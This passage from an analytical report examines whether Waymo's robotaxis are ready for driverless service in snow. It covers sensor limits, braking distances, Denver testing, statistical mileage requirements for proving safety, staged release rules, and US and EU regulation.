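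Those figures cover only the hours when something is falling. An older, much-quoted FHWA estimate is more than 1,300 deaths and 116,800 injuries a year on snowy, slushy or icy pavement, and nearly 900 deaths and 76,000 injuries during snowfall or sleet. These numbers haven't changed since at least 2009, so they are no guide to the present total, but the proportions are useful. If deaths on snowy pavement are still about 1.4 times those during snowfall, they would now be nearer 600 a year than 400.

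Michigan, which counts crashes by road condition, had 30,786 crashes on icy, snowy or slushy roads in the winter of 2022–23, 59 of them fatal, according to the State of Michigan's *Winter Driving*. About one crash in 520 was fatal, similar to Minnesota's one in 420 on snow and ice. On dry roads in Minnesota, one crash in 154 was fatal.

Winter driving has become safer. Crashes during snow or sleet killed an average of 817 people a year from 1996 to 2011, about twice the recent figure. In the 13 cities, the extra risk of a damage-only crash in winter precipitation fell from 28% in 1996 to 14% in 2010, and the extra risk of an injury crash fell from 22% to 7%. Black and Mote note that a study of ten Canadian cities up to 2002 found no such trend.

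SWOV's *The impact of the weather* (2023), a fact sheet from the Dutch road safety institute, argues that automatic braking and lane warnings should make recent crash rates in bad weather lower than those in older research. The main American estimates of risk in snow use crashes from 2014 or earlier, when far fewer cars had these systems. Using those estimates as a benchmark would therefore compare robotaxis with older cars than those now on the road.

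## Denver, Detroit and other cold cities: what winter testing has shown so far

Human drivers crash more often per mile in snow, but most slow down enough to keep those crashes mild. A driverless car also has to slow down, while finding the lane and spotting other road users with sensors that snow can block or disrupt. Waymo has tested on snow for years, almost certainly with a person at the wheel, and in September 2026 it opened a driverless service in Denver. It doesn't seem to have published any crash figures for snow, with or without a person in the driver's seat.

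### How snow affects the car

Before Waymo opens in a city, it maps the lane markers, stop signs and crosswalks, and its cars combine that map with what their sensors detect. Snow hides the painted markings and often the curbs. Frances Zhu, a Colorado School of Mines professor who studies how autonomous systems perceive their surroundings, says in Westword's *Will Denver's Snowless Winter Affect Waymo's Rollout?* that a car then has to rely on its map and the vehicles around it. Following other vehicles should work well on a busy street, but less well late at night when there are few to follow, or when their drivers can't see the lanes either.

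Waymo uses three kinds of sensors, and snow interferes with each differently. Camera images have little contrast when a white van is on a snow-covered street. Lidar, which measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses, picks up reflections from snowflakes, and the software can mistake these for small objects hanging in the air. Radar, which uses radio waves, gets through falling snow much better but gives a less detailed picture. Slush and ice can also stick to the sensor covers and, as Zhu puts it, "blind or degrade performance."

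If software filters out too few faint lidar returns, the car may brake for nothing, which is dangerous on a slippery road with someone close behind. Filtering out too many may remove the few reflections that come back from a distant pedestrian in a dark coat. Checking the lidar against radar and cameras makes this trade-off easier.

Snow also changes where cars park and drive. Plows push it into banks that cover the parking lane, so parked cars end up farther out, and drivers turn two lanes into one by following the tracks that others have left. A car that kept to the center of its mapped lane could end up partly in the path of oncoming traffic. Zhu says these systems struggle with inconsistent plowing and half-covered roads because they have trouble detecting cues that people use, such as curb edges and snowbanks. Snow can also hide the objects it covers, as Hughes (2026) points out in *Waymo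 is coming to Toronto. Will its self-driving cars be winter-ready?*, and a parked car under a foot of snow can look a lot like a snowbank.

### Stopping from 30 mph

Snow and ice also reduce the tires' grip. The distance a car needs to brake to a stop on a level road is:

braking distance = speed² ÷ (2 × grip × gravity)

Grip is the coefficient of friction, the braking force as a share of the car's weight. At 30 mph a car covers 44 feet per second, and gravity is 32.2 feet per second squared, so the braking distance is about 30 feet divided by the grip. The table also includes the distance the car travels before the brakes go on, assuming a delay of 1.5 seconds for a human driver and, as a guess, half a second for software.

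| Road | Grip | Braking distance | Total, human driver | Total, software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry pavement | 0.75 | 40 feet | 106 feet | 62 feet |
| Packed snow | 0.25 | 120 feet | 186 feet | 142 feet |
| Ice | 0.10 | 301 feet | 367 feet | 323 feet |

The grip figures are round numbers, and actual grip depends on the tires and the temperature. On a 5% downhill grade, gravity cancels half of the grip that ice provides, which doubles the braking distance to about 600 feet.

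The software's faster reaction cuts 44 feet from the stopping distance on every surface, a reduction of 42% on dry pavement, 24% on snow and only 12% on ice. Reacting quickly is probably one reason Waymo's cars do so well on dry streets. In winter, choosing the right speed beforehand matters more. A human driver who needs 106 feet to stop on dry pavement would have to slow to about 21 mph on snow and 15 mph on ice to stop in the same distance.

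To choose the right speed, a car needs to know how much grip the road has, but Zhu says black ice is "nearly invisible even to advanced sensors." If a car going 30 mph mistakes ice for packed snow and starts braking 120 feet from a stopped truck, it will still be going 23 mph when it reaches the truck.

### Waymo's sixth-generation system

Waymo designed its sixth-generation system of sensors, computers and software partly to deal with these problems. In Denver, the system runs on the Ojai, an electric van based on a Zeekr vehicle. The Ojai has lidar, radar, 13 cameras and better cleaning equipment for snow, according to Prentzel (2026), in *Waymo will offer public rides in Denver starting Tuesday*. Waymo told Westword that it had also written new radar algorithms to track objects better in rain and snow, and redesigned the lidar to see through bad weather.

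Waymo's *Creating an all-weather Driver* describes how the company sorts winter roads into types, including icy streets, well-plowed roads, tire tracks, light dustings, falling snow and slush. The software distinguishes snow, slush and ice from ordinary road. When a car detects less traction, it adjusts its speed, acceleration and braking, and shares that information with the other cars in the city.

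Cars in a fleet can warn each other about black ice, but only after one of them has reached it. Waymo launched in Denver with "dozens" of cars for 60 square miles. If 50 were on the road at once, there would be less than one per square mile, and many side streets would have no recent reading of road conditions. Local drivers may know which corner freezes every January, but the fleet would need some winters there to learn the same thing.

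Waymo tests the system on real roads, on closed courses and in simulation. On closed courses, engineers can make a car slide on purpose to see how it handles losing traction, without endangering anyone else. Waymo has used simulation to try weather it may never meet in testing, such as a snowstorm in New Orleans like the once-in-a-century one there in early 2025. But neither method shows how often a car will meet a bad combination of ice, traffic and parked cars on an ordinary winter commute. A simulation's accuracy also depends on how well it models the road's grip.

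### How far the cars have driven in snow

For years Waymo has driven regularly in upstate New York, Michigan's Upper Peninsula and the Sierra Nevada. By October 2025 it had covered what it called "tens of thousands of miles" in varied snowy conditions. Even 100,000 miles would be less than 0.04% of the 271 million driverless miles in Waymo's safety comparison. At its spring 2026 pace, Waymo's whole fleet drives 100,000 miles in under five hours.

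Waymo hasn't said who was at the wheel for those snow miles, but a trained specialist was almost certainly in the driver's seat. In July 2025 a Waymo representative said the company had "not yet validated" its system for driverless operation in snow, including snow on the ground (The Denver Gazette, 2025). The snow miles are therefore a different kind of evidence from the 271 million, because a specialist can take over before a slide turns into a crash, keeping a crash out of the record. Tesla's figures for supervised driving have the same limitation.

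It is also unclear what counts as a snow mile. Waymo's list of winter road types includes well-plowed roads, where the tires may be on bare pavement. If the total includes many of those miles, it overstates how far the cars have driven on snow, slush and ice.

Some of the missing crash data may already exist, because Waymo also has to report crashes to NHTSA when a specialist is supervising the automation. A researcher could search those reports for crashes on snowy roads, but without the number of miles driven, the count would be as hard to interpret as Tesla's. California's testing mileage data should also include Waymo's Sierra Nevada tests on the state's public roads, but the state doesn't break that mileage down by weather.

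### Denver's dry winter

Waymo brought about a dozen cars to Denver on September 2, 2025, with human drivers at the wheel, according to Axios' *Waymo's self-driving vehicles debut in Denver* (2025). Some were Jaguars with the fifth-generation driving system, and the rest were Zeekrs with the sixth. The company planned to open the service to the public in early 2026. Denver then had its hottest and driest winter in nearly a century, which left little snow to test in.

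A normal winter might have added a lot to Waymo's record of driving in snow. The fleet averaged about 145 miles per car per day in spring 2026, if all of the nearly 3,900 vehicles in the June recall were in service. At that rate, a dozen test cars would need about a month of snowy days to add 50,000 miles, and the cars in Denver had far fewer.

Sandy Karp, a Waymo spokesperson, said the dry season hadn't changed the company's plans because what one car learns benefits the whole fleet. Waymo told Denver7 (*Despite not-so-snowy winter, Waymo still steering toward 2026 Denver rollout*) that its cars had "years of experience navigating snow" and had encountered lake-effect snow in the Midwest and freezing rain in the Northeast that season. In March 2026 it released videos of its cars driving in snow in Denver, Detroit, Houston, New York, Philadelphia and Washington.

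Karp's argument holds for some parts of the problem. Snowflakes reflect laser pulses in much the same way in Minneapolis as in Denver, and the physics of braking is the same. But cities differ in how soon they plow side streets, how wide those streets are and how often snow melts in the afternoon and refreezes overnight. Waymo describes snow as a spectrum of conditions, which is a good reason to collect evidence in each city. The videos show that the cars can handle some snowy streets, but Waymo chose the clips, so they can't show how often something goes wrong.

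In July 2026 Waymo (2026) announced that its cars would soon run in Denver without a specialist at the wheel, at first for employees only. Public rides began on September 1. By then the company had tested for a year, which included only one winter.

### Who can ride, and whether the cars drive in snow

Waymo's Denver service doesn't seem to be open to everyone yet. In *Welcoming our first riders in Denver, San Diego, and Tampa* (2026), Waymo said it would gradually admit riders from the tens of thousands who had signed up in each city. On October 14 it announced that anyone could hail a ride in San Diego and Tampa, which had opened on the same day as Denver. Neither that announcement nor Waymo's later posts that month included Denver, and Waymo gave no reason. The approaching winter might be one, but a shortage of cars could also explain the delay.

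As of early December 2026, there seem to be no public reports of a driverless passenger trip in snow in Denver. The Next Web reported that Waymo didn't say at the launch whether its cars would drive in snow. The company has said that its cars come to a safe stop when conditions get bad enough. A spokesperson also told Smart Cities Dive that Waymo would pause for snowfall in the immediate future, which suggests that such trips are rare or haven't happened.

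Still, a fleet that pauses for snow will probably drive a few snow miles. A storm can arrive earlier than forecast, and cars already out have to finish their trips and return to a depot. If 50 cars each had 5 miles to go, they would drive 250 miles in snow. Pulling over isn't always safe, because snowbanks may fill the places where a car would normally stop, and a car stranded in the lane can block the plow.

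If Waymo let the cars run on snowy days, fifty of them driving 145 miles a day would add about 7,000 miles each snowy day. Two weeks of such days could match the company's total snow mileage up to October 2025, this time with no one at the wheel. That would still be far too few miles to measure a crash rate, but it would reveal common problems.

Waymo's launch announcement told riders that its cars have 94% fewer crashes with a serious injury or worse than human drivers do. That figure was accurate for the 220 million miles it covered, all of which were in five areas with almost no snow. In Chicago in February 2026, Waymo listed the demands of winter weather among the things its system can adapt to, and cited its safety record in the next sentence (Waymo, 2026). Readers in either city could easily take the number as a claim about winter, which the data do not support.

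### Plans in other cold cities

The table covers Waymo's plans only.

| City | Work so far | Public rides |
|---|---|---|
| Denver | Testing from September 2025, driverless from summer 2026 | Since September 2026, by invitation |
| Minneapolis | Testing with a driver from November 2025 | No date |
| Detroit | Years of testing nearby, sixth-generation cars from winter 2025–26 | Planned for 2026 |
| Chicago | Early groundwork from February 2026 | No date |
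| Toronto | Mapping and testing with a driver from fall 2026 | Planned for 2028 |
| Munich | Mapping from fall 2026 | Planned for late 2027 |

Minneapolis is probably the best test of ordinary winter driving among these cities, because snow there can stay on the ground for months. Waymo started with a mix of Jaguars and Zeekrs, and MPR News' *Waymo is coming to Minneapolis* (2025) reported that each had a driver at the wheel. Karp later cited "routine snowstorms in Minneapolis" as part of the fleet's experience, so Waymo apparently got some winter driving there that it didn't get in Denver.

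Waymo has an engineering team in Novi, near Detroit, that has tested in the region for years, according to DBusiness' *Waymo to Bring its Autonomous Vehicle Service to Metro Detroit in 2026* (2025). Tesla's robotaxis had also appeared on Detroit's streets by November 10, 2026, according to WJR's *Can Robotaxis Handle Michigan Winters?* (2026), which described both companies' work there as testing. It isn't clear whether Tesla's cars had anyone at the wheel.

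Tesla uses only cameras, which keeps its cars cheaper, while Waymo adds radar and lidar. A camera-only car doesn't have to filter out lidar returns from snowflakes, but it has no other type of sensor to fall back on if slush covers a lens or heavy snow hides the road. A winter with both fleets on the same streets would allow a fairly good comparison if each company published its miles and crashes in that city. Waymo publishes these figures for its established areas, but Tesla has never published its robotaxi mileage by city.

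Toronto has the longest schedule. Ontario approved Waymo for its pilot program for automated cars, and the first phase includes detailed street mapping and test runs with a driver at the wheel, according to *Waymo to launch robotaxis in Toronto under pilot program for self-driving vehicles* (Reynolds, 2026). An opening in 2028 would give the company at least one full winter there, and probably two, before it carries passengers, compared with one in Denver that had very little snow.

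### Ice in the South

Atlanta, Austin and Nashville get little snow but occasional ice storms, and Waymo already runs driverless cars there. Under its policy of pausing for bad weather, Waymo would close these services on the worst days. It doesn't publish a list of closures, so outsiders can't add up how many hours the services were closed.

Like the Bay Area storm pauses, a closure of a day or two would barely change Waymo's published comparison. The bigger problem is that Waymo learns little about ice from the southern cities where it already runs driverless cars.

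Black and Mote found that winter precipitation in Atlanta clearly increased crashes overnight but not in the afternoon. A company that wants to gain experience with ice cautiously might therefore do better to start in daylight, when traffic and sun have had time to clear the main roads.

### Winter services outside the United States

Companies in Europe have tested self-driving cars on snow for years. The Russian company Yandex was running test cars on snowy Moscow streets by early 2018, and the Finnish company Sensible 4 developed its software for winter roads. Those trials had staff on board, so, like Waymo's snow miles, they can't show how often a driverless car would crash.

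Europe's first commercial robotaxi service is in Zagreb, The Next Web reports. Zagreb gets snow most winters, so the service could provide early data on commercial winter driving if its cars keep running through the winter and the operator publishes the results.

In the United States, Waymo largely decides which weather its cars can drive in. Its plan for Munich will fall under Regulation (EU) 2022/1426, which covers the approval of automated driving systems. Under that regulation, regulators approve weather limits as part of a system's operating domain. A car that reaches the edge of that domain must carry out a "minimal risk" maneuver, usually a controlled stop.

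With a written limit, researchers comparing crash rates would know which winter hours to leave out of the human benchmark. But the limit wouldn't show that the car drives well within it. As of September, no European approval covered a winter like Munich's.

### What independent engineers expect

Outside experts mostly see snow as a difficult but solvable problem. The specialists Hughes interviewed about Toronto said that the difficulties with snow-covered objects and sensors can be overcome, but that Waymo will need more training data and time. Zhu raises more specific concerns about hidden markings, uneven plowing and black ice, and Waymo's new sensor covers and radar don't address all of them.

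Changing Lanes' *Automated Driving in Winter Conditions*, an interview with Steven Waslander of the University of Toronto, emphasizes how little time a car has to correct a mistake on a slippery road. Waslander leads a program with six faculty members and 30 researchers working on snow, ice and severe weather. The program's size suggests the basic research isn't finished, although Waymo has far more money and data than a university group.

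In late 2025 Gizmodo concluded that the robotaxis wouldn't be ready for the coming winter. It also described a possible improvement called gated imaging, in which a camera opens its shutter only when light returns from a chosen distance, so nearby snowflakes don't show up. The person promoting it said companies could add it without building a new sensor system. Gated imaging might help with falling snow, but it wouldn't improve the tires' grip on the road.

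In 2025, Waymo told The Denver Gazette that its newer systems had been trained for harsher weather but still needed validation. Karp also listed practical problems that Waymo was still working on in March 2026, such as finding pickup spots around snowbanks and charging cars in freezing temperatures. Snowbanks can also make drop-offs unsafe, since a passenger who can't reach the sidewalk may have to get out into traffic.

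Waymo doesn't seem to have announced since then that it has finished validating driverless operation in snow. Until it does, the pauses are a better guide to what it trusts the Ojai to do today than its all-weather advertising, which describes what it designed the van to do.

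## The evidence that driverless winter service would need

Somebody has to decide that Waymo's cars are safe enough before they carry passengers through snow in Denver. The most direct evidence would be a lower crash rate on snow than that of people driving the same streets in the same weather. Denver is a good city to study because it has both driverless cars and substantial snow, but its driverless fleet is still small and has no published winter crash rate.

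### How many miles a crash rate needs

In 2016, Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, calculated how far driverless cars would have to drive to show that they were safer than people. They did the work for RAND, a nonprofit research organization, and began with the best record a fleet could have, which is no failures at all. If F is the human failure rate per mile and C is the level of confidence, the failure-free miles needed are:

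n = ln(1 − C) ÷ ln(1 − F)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. At 95% confidence the top of the fraction is about −3, and when F is tiny the bottom is almost exactly −F, so the answer is about 3 ÷ F. Statisticians call this shortcut the rule of three. A fleet no better than human drivers still has a 5% chance of having no crashes over a distance in which people would have three on average.

The United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million vehicle miles in 2013. A driverless fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving around the clock at 25 mph would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

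A real fleet will have some failures, which makes the test much longer. If its death rate were 20% below the human rate, showing this with 95% confidence and 80% power (an 80% chance of detecting the advantage) would take about 11 billion miles, or five centuries for the same hundred cars. Injuries are more common than deaths, so the same test for injuries would take 161 million miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove the cars safe by test-driving them before release.

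Waymo's fleet is now larger than the hundred cars assumed in that calculation. At its spring 2026 pace, it drives 275 million miles in under a year and a half. On snow, though, Waymo is roughly where developers were in 2016. It has driven few miles, almost certainly with a person at the wheel. Kalra and Paddock note that their methods also work for cars that drive only in some conditions, as long as the human benchmark covers the same conditions.

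### A test for snow in one city

A fleet much safer than human drivers could often fail a test that requires zero crashes. Suppose Waymo's cars crash a fifth as often as people do on snow, which is roughly their current advantage on city streets. Over the distance in which people would have three crashes, the cars would average 0.6 and would have a 45% chance of at least one, and so of failing the test.

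A better test allows a few crashes and covers more distance. The table uses exact Poisson probabilities. In each row, a fleet no safer than human drivers has at most a 5% chance of passing.

| Crashes the fleet may have | Crashes people would have had over the same miles | Chance that a fleet with a fifth of the human rate passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 55% |
| 1 | 4.75 | 75% |
| 2 | 6.3 | 87% |

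The last row is a realistic test because it has more than 80% power. Kalra and Paddock's formula for this kind of test doesn't work here because it relies on an approximation that needs about 30 crashes. It would give a mileage on which people average 1.9 crashes, which is too few miles even for a record with no crashes.

If people have 7.5 injury crashes per million snow miles, about twice the human benchmark of 3.77 on Waymo's safety page, the injury test takes 6.3 ÷ 7.5, or about 0.84 million snow miles. If the serious-injury benchmark of 0.21 per million miles stays the same in snow, because people slow down and their crashes are milder, the serious-injury test takes about 30 million snow miles.

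The 7.5 figure is on the high side, given what studies of human crashes in snow found. It also starts from a benchmark that includes San Francisco, which raises the average. Human drivers in Waymo's four other areas have about 2.49 injury crashes per million miles.

| Human injury crashes per million snow miles | How the figure arises | Snow miles needed |
|---|---|---|
| 9.7 | 3.77 × 2.56, the top of the range for 13 US cities | 0.65 million |
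| 7.5 | 3.77 × 2 | 0.84 million |
| 6.0 | 3.77 × 1.59, the central estimate for those cities | 1.05 million |
| 4.6 | 3.77 × 1.22, the bottom of the range | 1.37 million |
| 4.0 | 2.49 × 1.59, leaving out San Francisco | 1.6 million |

Denver has no benchmark yet, so the last row may be the safest to use for planning. Leaving out San Francisco also lowers the serious-injury benchmark to about 0.13 per million miles, so that test would need nearly 50 million snow miles.

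The required mileage depends most on how much safer than human drivers the fleet is assumed to be. The software's quicker reactions shorten the stopping distance by a much smaller percentage on ice than on dry pavement, so a fivefold advantage may not hold in winter. If the cars crashed half as often as people in snow, the injury test would take about 2.6 million miles at the 7.5 rate, and the fleet could have up to 12 crashes and still pass. If they crashed only 20% less often, Kalra and Paddock's formula gives about 16 million miles.

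The test also assumes that crashes are independent. If one software fault on black ice always produced two crashes, the test would need twice the miles. The operator has to set the mileage in advance. If it checked the results at each row of the first table and declared success the first time they met the condition, a fleet no better than people would pass about 9% of the time instead of 5%.

### From miles to winters

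How long the test takes depends on how many cars are running and how much of their driving is on snow. Waymo had a "couple dozen" vehicles in Denver in August 2026 and planned to have hundreds in Colorado, according to The Colorado Sun's *Waymo cars will land in Denver "soon"* (2026). The table assumes each car drives 145 miles a day, the fleet's average in spring 2026, and that 5% of its yearly miles are snow miles. The 5% is a guess, equivalent to about 18 full days a year with snow falling or lying on the road.

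| Cars in Denver | Snow miles per winter | Winters to reach 0.84 million | Winters to reach 1.6 million | Winters to reach 30 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.13 million | 6.3 | 12 | 227 |
| 200 | 0.53 million | 1.6 | 3 | 57 |
| 500 | 1.3 million | 0.6 | 1.2 | 23 |

A few hundred robotaxis could produce a useful injury comparison in one to three winters, provided that they drive in the snow instead of pausing for it. A Denver fleet of any plausible size would be too small to produce one for serious injuries. That would require pooling data from several cold cities, which would obscure the differences between them.

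Winters also vary, and the one in which Waymo tested in Denver was unusually dry. If 200 cars drove only 1% of their miles in snow, they would need eight such winters to drive 0.84 million snow miles.

An operator could pass this test for snow in general long before it could show that its cars also crash less often than human drivers in the worst conditions, such as ice. If a tenth of the snow miles were on ice, and people crashed as often on ice as on other snowy roads, the fleet would need about 8.4 million snow miles to run the same test on ice alone.

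### The records the comparison needs

A count of snow miles is only one side of the comparison. An outside researcher would need five sets of records.

| Record | Who could supply it | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Snow miles, split by road state (ice, slush, falling snow, tire tracks, light dusting, plowed) | The operator | Keeps plowed pavement from passing as experience on snow |
| Hourly weather, matched to the trips | Weather stations and the operator | Checks the operator's own labels |
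| The area, start, end and reason for every weather pause | The operator | Shows which hours to leave out for human drivers |
| Human crashes in the same hours and neighborhoods | Police files | Gives the human crash count |
| Human miles in those hours | Traffic counters or vehicle-tracking data | Turns that count into a rate |

The pause records matter because storms get worse as they go on. Suppose snow starts at 6 a.m. and Waymo parks its cars at 9 a.m., when the streets begin to freeze. If human drivers have 6 crashes before 9 a.m. and 30 between 9 a.m. and 2 p.m., a fair comparison counts only the 6. A whole-day comparison would count all 36 and make the fleet look far safer than it is.

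The last record, human miles in snow, is the hardest to get. A researcher could count vehicles on some of Denver's main streets during storms and on dry days, then reduce the normal mileage in proportion. This would give a range of estimates. The highest plausible mileage would be the sensible one to use, because it gives the lowest human crash rate and so the strictest test for the robotaxi.

Companies don't have to publish any of this evidence. Teoh and colleagues at IIHS want a national requirement for companies to report their miles by month and location, with driverless miles kept separate from supervised ones. They found that reading crash descriptions by hand can't keep up with the growth of the fleets, and they want researchers to be able to download the latest data and get a result straight away.

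Monthly mileage would help a good deal in winter even though the proposal doesn't ask for miles by weather. If Waymo reported 900,000 driverless miles in Denver for January, about what 200 cars would drive, and weather records showed snow on the roads for a fifth of the month, an outsider could estimate that up to 180,000 of those miles were driven in snow. A list of service pauses would allow a lower, more realistic estimate. Reporting snow miles separately would be better still, and a citywide total would reveal nothing about individual trips.

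### What can stand in before the miles exist

Nobody can collect driverless snow miles before letting driverless cars onto snow, so the first decision has to rest on other evidence.

Supervised miles are the easiest to get, and Waymo had tens of thousands of them in snow by October 2025. Even 100,000 miles without an injury crash would prove little, because average drivers, at 7.5 injury crashes per million miles, would have none over that distance nearly half the time. The moments when the specialist takes over are more informative. Kalra and Paddock describe how developers review these moments to work out what the car would have done by itself and whether it would have crashed. Two takeovers that each prevented a probable crash in 100,000 snow miles would suggest a rate of 20 crashes per million miles without the specialist. But that figure depends on a guess about what would have happened,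 and on how readily the specialist takes over, since nervous specialists do so sooner.

The human specialist in the car can also cause a crash. The Colorado Sun found one Denver incident in the federal data for the year to August 2026. A specialist had switched off the automation in a construction zone and hit a parked pickup while steering closer to the curb.

On a closed track, engineers can measure the grip of an icy surface and then repeatedly send the car toward a dummy pedestrian. The rule of three applies here too, so 300 runs without a collision would show, with 95% confidence, that the car hits the dummy in fewer than 1% of such encounters. Testing ordinary drivers on the same course with the same tires would give a better human comparison than street data can.

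Whether a 1% failure rate is good enough depends on how often that emergency happens on real streets. If a car met one every 1,000 snow miles, it would crash 10 times per million snow miles. That is more than the 7.5 injury crashes assumed for human drivers, though many of the 10 would hurt nobody. A track test can measure the failure rate per emergency, but not how many emergencies a car would meet in a Denver winter.

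Simulation can try far more combinations of ice, traffic and parked cars than a track can, but its results depend on how accurately it models the road. Suppose a simulation sets the friction coefficient of an icy street at 0.15 when it is really 0.10. Braking from 30 mph would take 200 feet in the simulation and 300 feet on the street, so the real car would still be going about 17 mph where the simulated one stopped. Engineers can catch this error by repeating some of the track runs in simulation and comparing the stopping distances. That check tests braking, but it doesn't show that the simulated drivers around the car behave as people do in a snowstorm.

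Waymo could also simulate its software in place of the human drivers in winter crashes, as it did with fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. There are plenty to simulate, since Minnesota alone had about 2,200 injury crashes on snow, ice or frost in 2023. This would be a harder test than the Chandler one, because a sober, attentive driver can still slide off an icy road. The results would also be less exact, because police files describe the road surface with a word such as "snow" rather than a measurement. Waymo would have to simulate each crash at a range of grip levels and report how often its car avoided the crash at the lowest. Reconstructions would also leave out new kinds of crashes that a driverless car might have, for example by stopping in a lane that a plow is about to clear.

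Independent tests of driving behavior are less developed. Liu, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, propose two tests that an outside body could run without knowing how the software works. The lead author, Henry Liu, leads Mcity and has criticized Waymo's pooled mileage.

The team's Driver Licensing Test puts a car through 14 common situations, such as another vehicle cutting in, which together represent 71.5% of crash types in city driving. It runs each case three times, and one collision counts as a failure. The Driving Intelligence Test places the car in simulated traffic modeled on real driving, makes dangerous events more common than in reality, and then scales the results back down. If cut-ins were 100 times as frequent, for example, each resulting crash would count as a hundredth of a crash. This gives an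 estimated crash rate without billions of miles of simulated driving.

They tried both tests on Autoware.Universe, a free, open-source driving system. It passed 6 of the 14 situations according to the paper's abstract and 8 according to its main text, and its estimated crash rate was about 1,000 times that of human drivers. It also got stuck at certain roundabouts during testing, a problem its developers then fixed. On Mcity's track, a Tesla using FSD passed the two situations the team tried.

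All of this was in normal weather, and the tests would need to be rebuilt for snow. Liu and colleagues grade the difficulty of a cut-in by comparing how hard the car must brake to avoid a collision with how hard people braked in 11,701 recorded cut-ins. Packed snow with a friction coefficient of 0.25 limits braking to 0.25 g. A cut-in that requires braking at 0.4 g calls for a firm stop on dry pavement, but a car on that snow couldn't brake hard enough to avoid the collision. The grades would therefore have to be based on recordings of people driving in snow, who also leave larger gaps. With those recordings, the Driving Intelligence Test could become the best available substitute for road miles, because it is the only one of these methods that an outsider could run to get a crash rate before release.

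### Extending the safety case to snow

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Waymo writes one to show that its cars pose no unreasonable risk, and it treats the published crash comparison as a later check on that argument. Waymo says on its safety page that crashing less often than human drivers doesn't settle what is "safe enough." Teoh and colleagues make a similar point. The industry standard UL 4600 covers how to assess safety cases for automated vehicles.

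Adding snow to the operating domain means finding each step in the existing argument that relies on the unstated assumption of a dry or wet road. Some of these steps will still hold on snow, but others will need new evidence.

| Claim | Does the dry-road evidence still apply? | Evidence to add |
|---|---|---|
| The car obeys signals and gives way | Mostly | Tests with snow-covered signs and lane markings |
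| The car drives slowly enough to stop in time | No | Track braking, and grip estimates checked against measurements |
| The car recognizes snow that is beyond its limits | No | Records from storms that arrived early or got worse quickly |
| A car that gives up doesn't endanger others | Partly | Logs of stranded cars, blocked plows and delayed ambulances |

The third and fourth claims probably deserve the most attention. An operator that allows only light snow relies on its cars to recognize when the snow is no longer light. Its cars have failed at a similar task before, when they detected standing water and kept driving.

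Waymo argues that each good result after a release builds confidence that its process will work in new places. That is reasonable for a new city with familiar weather. The process has a more mixed record with new conditions, since it approved cars that later drove into floods and closed freeway lanes. A safety case for snow should explain what Waymo changed in the process after those failures.

### A staged release with stop rules

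Kalra and Paddock recommend what they call adaptive regulation, in which the rules start with pilot studies designed to produce new knowledge, a review board looks at the results on a fixed schedule, and the requirements change with what it learns. For snow in Denver, that could mean running empty cars on plowed streets in daylight, then carrying employees, then carrying the public in light snow, and only then driving on unplowed side streets, in darkness and in heavier snow. Each step would have its own mileage target.

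Each step also needs a stopping rule, written down before the step starts. For example, if the first step covers 200,000 snow miles, human drivers would average 1.5 injury crashes over that distance at the rate of 7.5 per million miles, and the operator could agree to stop at the second injury crash.

- If the cars crash a fifth as often as people, the rule stops them by mistake about 4% of the time.
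- If they crash as often as people, it stops them 44% of the time.
- If they crash three times as often, it stops them 94% of the time.

The rule can catch a disastrous safety record but may miss a mediocre one, and 200,000 miles is too few to do much better. Injury crashes are also a late warning, so the operator should count slides, cars stuck in snow and misjudged stops. It should halt the service in every cold city when one type of fault repeats, because the cars run much the same software. Waymo's freeway service either lacked a rule like that in spring 2026 or didn't follow it, since the Bay Area incursions came after the ones in Phoenix.

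Waymo has paused service both before and after problems occurred. Semafor's *Waymo suspends services in six US cities after flooding* (2026) reports that the company suspended service in those six cities in May 2026 after its cars drove onto flooded roads, and that a video showed one in Atlanta in water almost up to its headlights. Waymo's Bay Area closure in November came before the storm. A written rule would let outsiders see in advance which conditions trigger a pause and what evidence is needed to resume service.

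### Who sets the weather limit

In California, the DMV decides whether driverless cars can use public roads. A company must name the operating domain in its application, and the DMV issues a permit only if it is satisfied that the cars pose no unreasonable risk. The company also needs approval before certain changes, such as covering a larger area, according to the California Public Utilities Commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026). The CPUC's review covers passenger safety, including what happens to riders during major disruptions, but its August letter to Waymo does not mention weather.

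The letter also shows how little say a city has. San Diego's transit agency objected that stalled Waymos could block its buses and trolleys. CPUC staff ruled that the objection was outside the scope of their review because the DMV regulates driving safety. Under rules like California's, a city that had to plow around stranded robotaxis would have the same difficulty getting anyone to act on its complaint.

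Colorado leaves even more up to the company. The Colorado Sun reports that a 2017 state law allows driverless cars as long as they obey state and federal road rules, and that Waymo chose its own boundaries in Denver. By that account, Waymo could also decide whether to drive in snow. State troopers can pull a driverless car over but can't write a ticket, because Colorado law doesn't count the operating company as a driver. As of August, Denver police could find no moving violations issued to Waymo.

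Federal vehicle standards don't address automated driving, so a car could meet every standard and still drive into a wall (Blumenthal and Fraade-Blanar, 2020). In January 2025 NHTSA proposed AV STEP, a federal review program for driverless operations, but companies would join it voluntarily. The agency's strongest power is to act on defects, as it did over flooded roads and closed freeway lanes. For snow, it would normally act after the problem had appeared on public streets.

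The European Union has the most direct rules on weather, because regulators there approve a system's weather limits along with the system itself. Under small-series approval, a maker can register at most 1,500 fully automated vehicles a year across the EU, according to a figure from the German authority reported by The Next Web. If all 1,500 worked in snowy cities and drove as much as Waymo's American cars, with 5% of their miles on snow, they would cover about 4 million snow miles in a winter. That would be plenty for the injury test but far too little for the serious-injury test.

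An approved weather limit is hard to set because the regulator needs evidence that barely exists yet. Colorado's approach lets a company start sooner but gives nobody outside the company the right to see that evidence.

### Starting early or waiting

The case for starting early comes mostly from another RAND study, *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017), in which Nidhi Kalra and David Groves modeled 500 possible futures. In all of them, releasing driverless cars when they were only a little safer than people saved more lives in the long run than waiting. In one example, cars 10% safer than people went on sale in 2020 and saved 1.1 million lives by 2070, while waiting until 2040 for nearly perfect cars saved 580,000. Early release did better because the cars spread sooner and improved with the miles they drove. RAND disclosed that Kalra's spouse ran Nuro, a self-driving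 company, and said this had no influence on the research.

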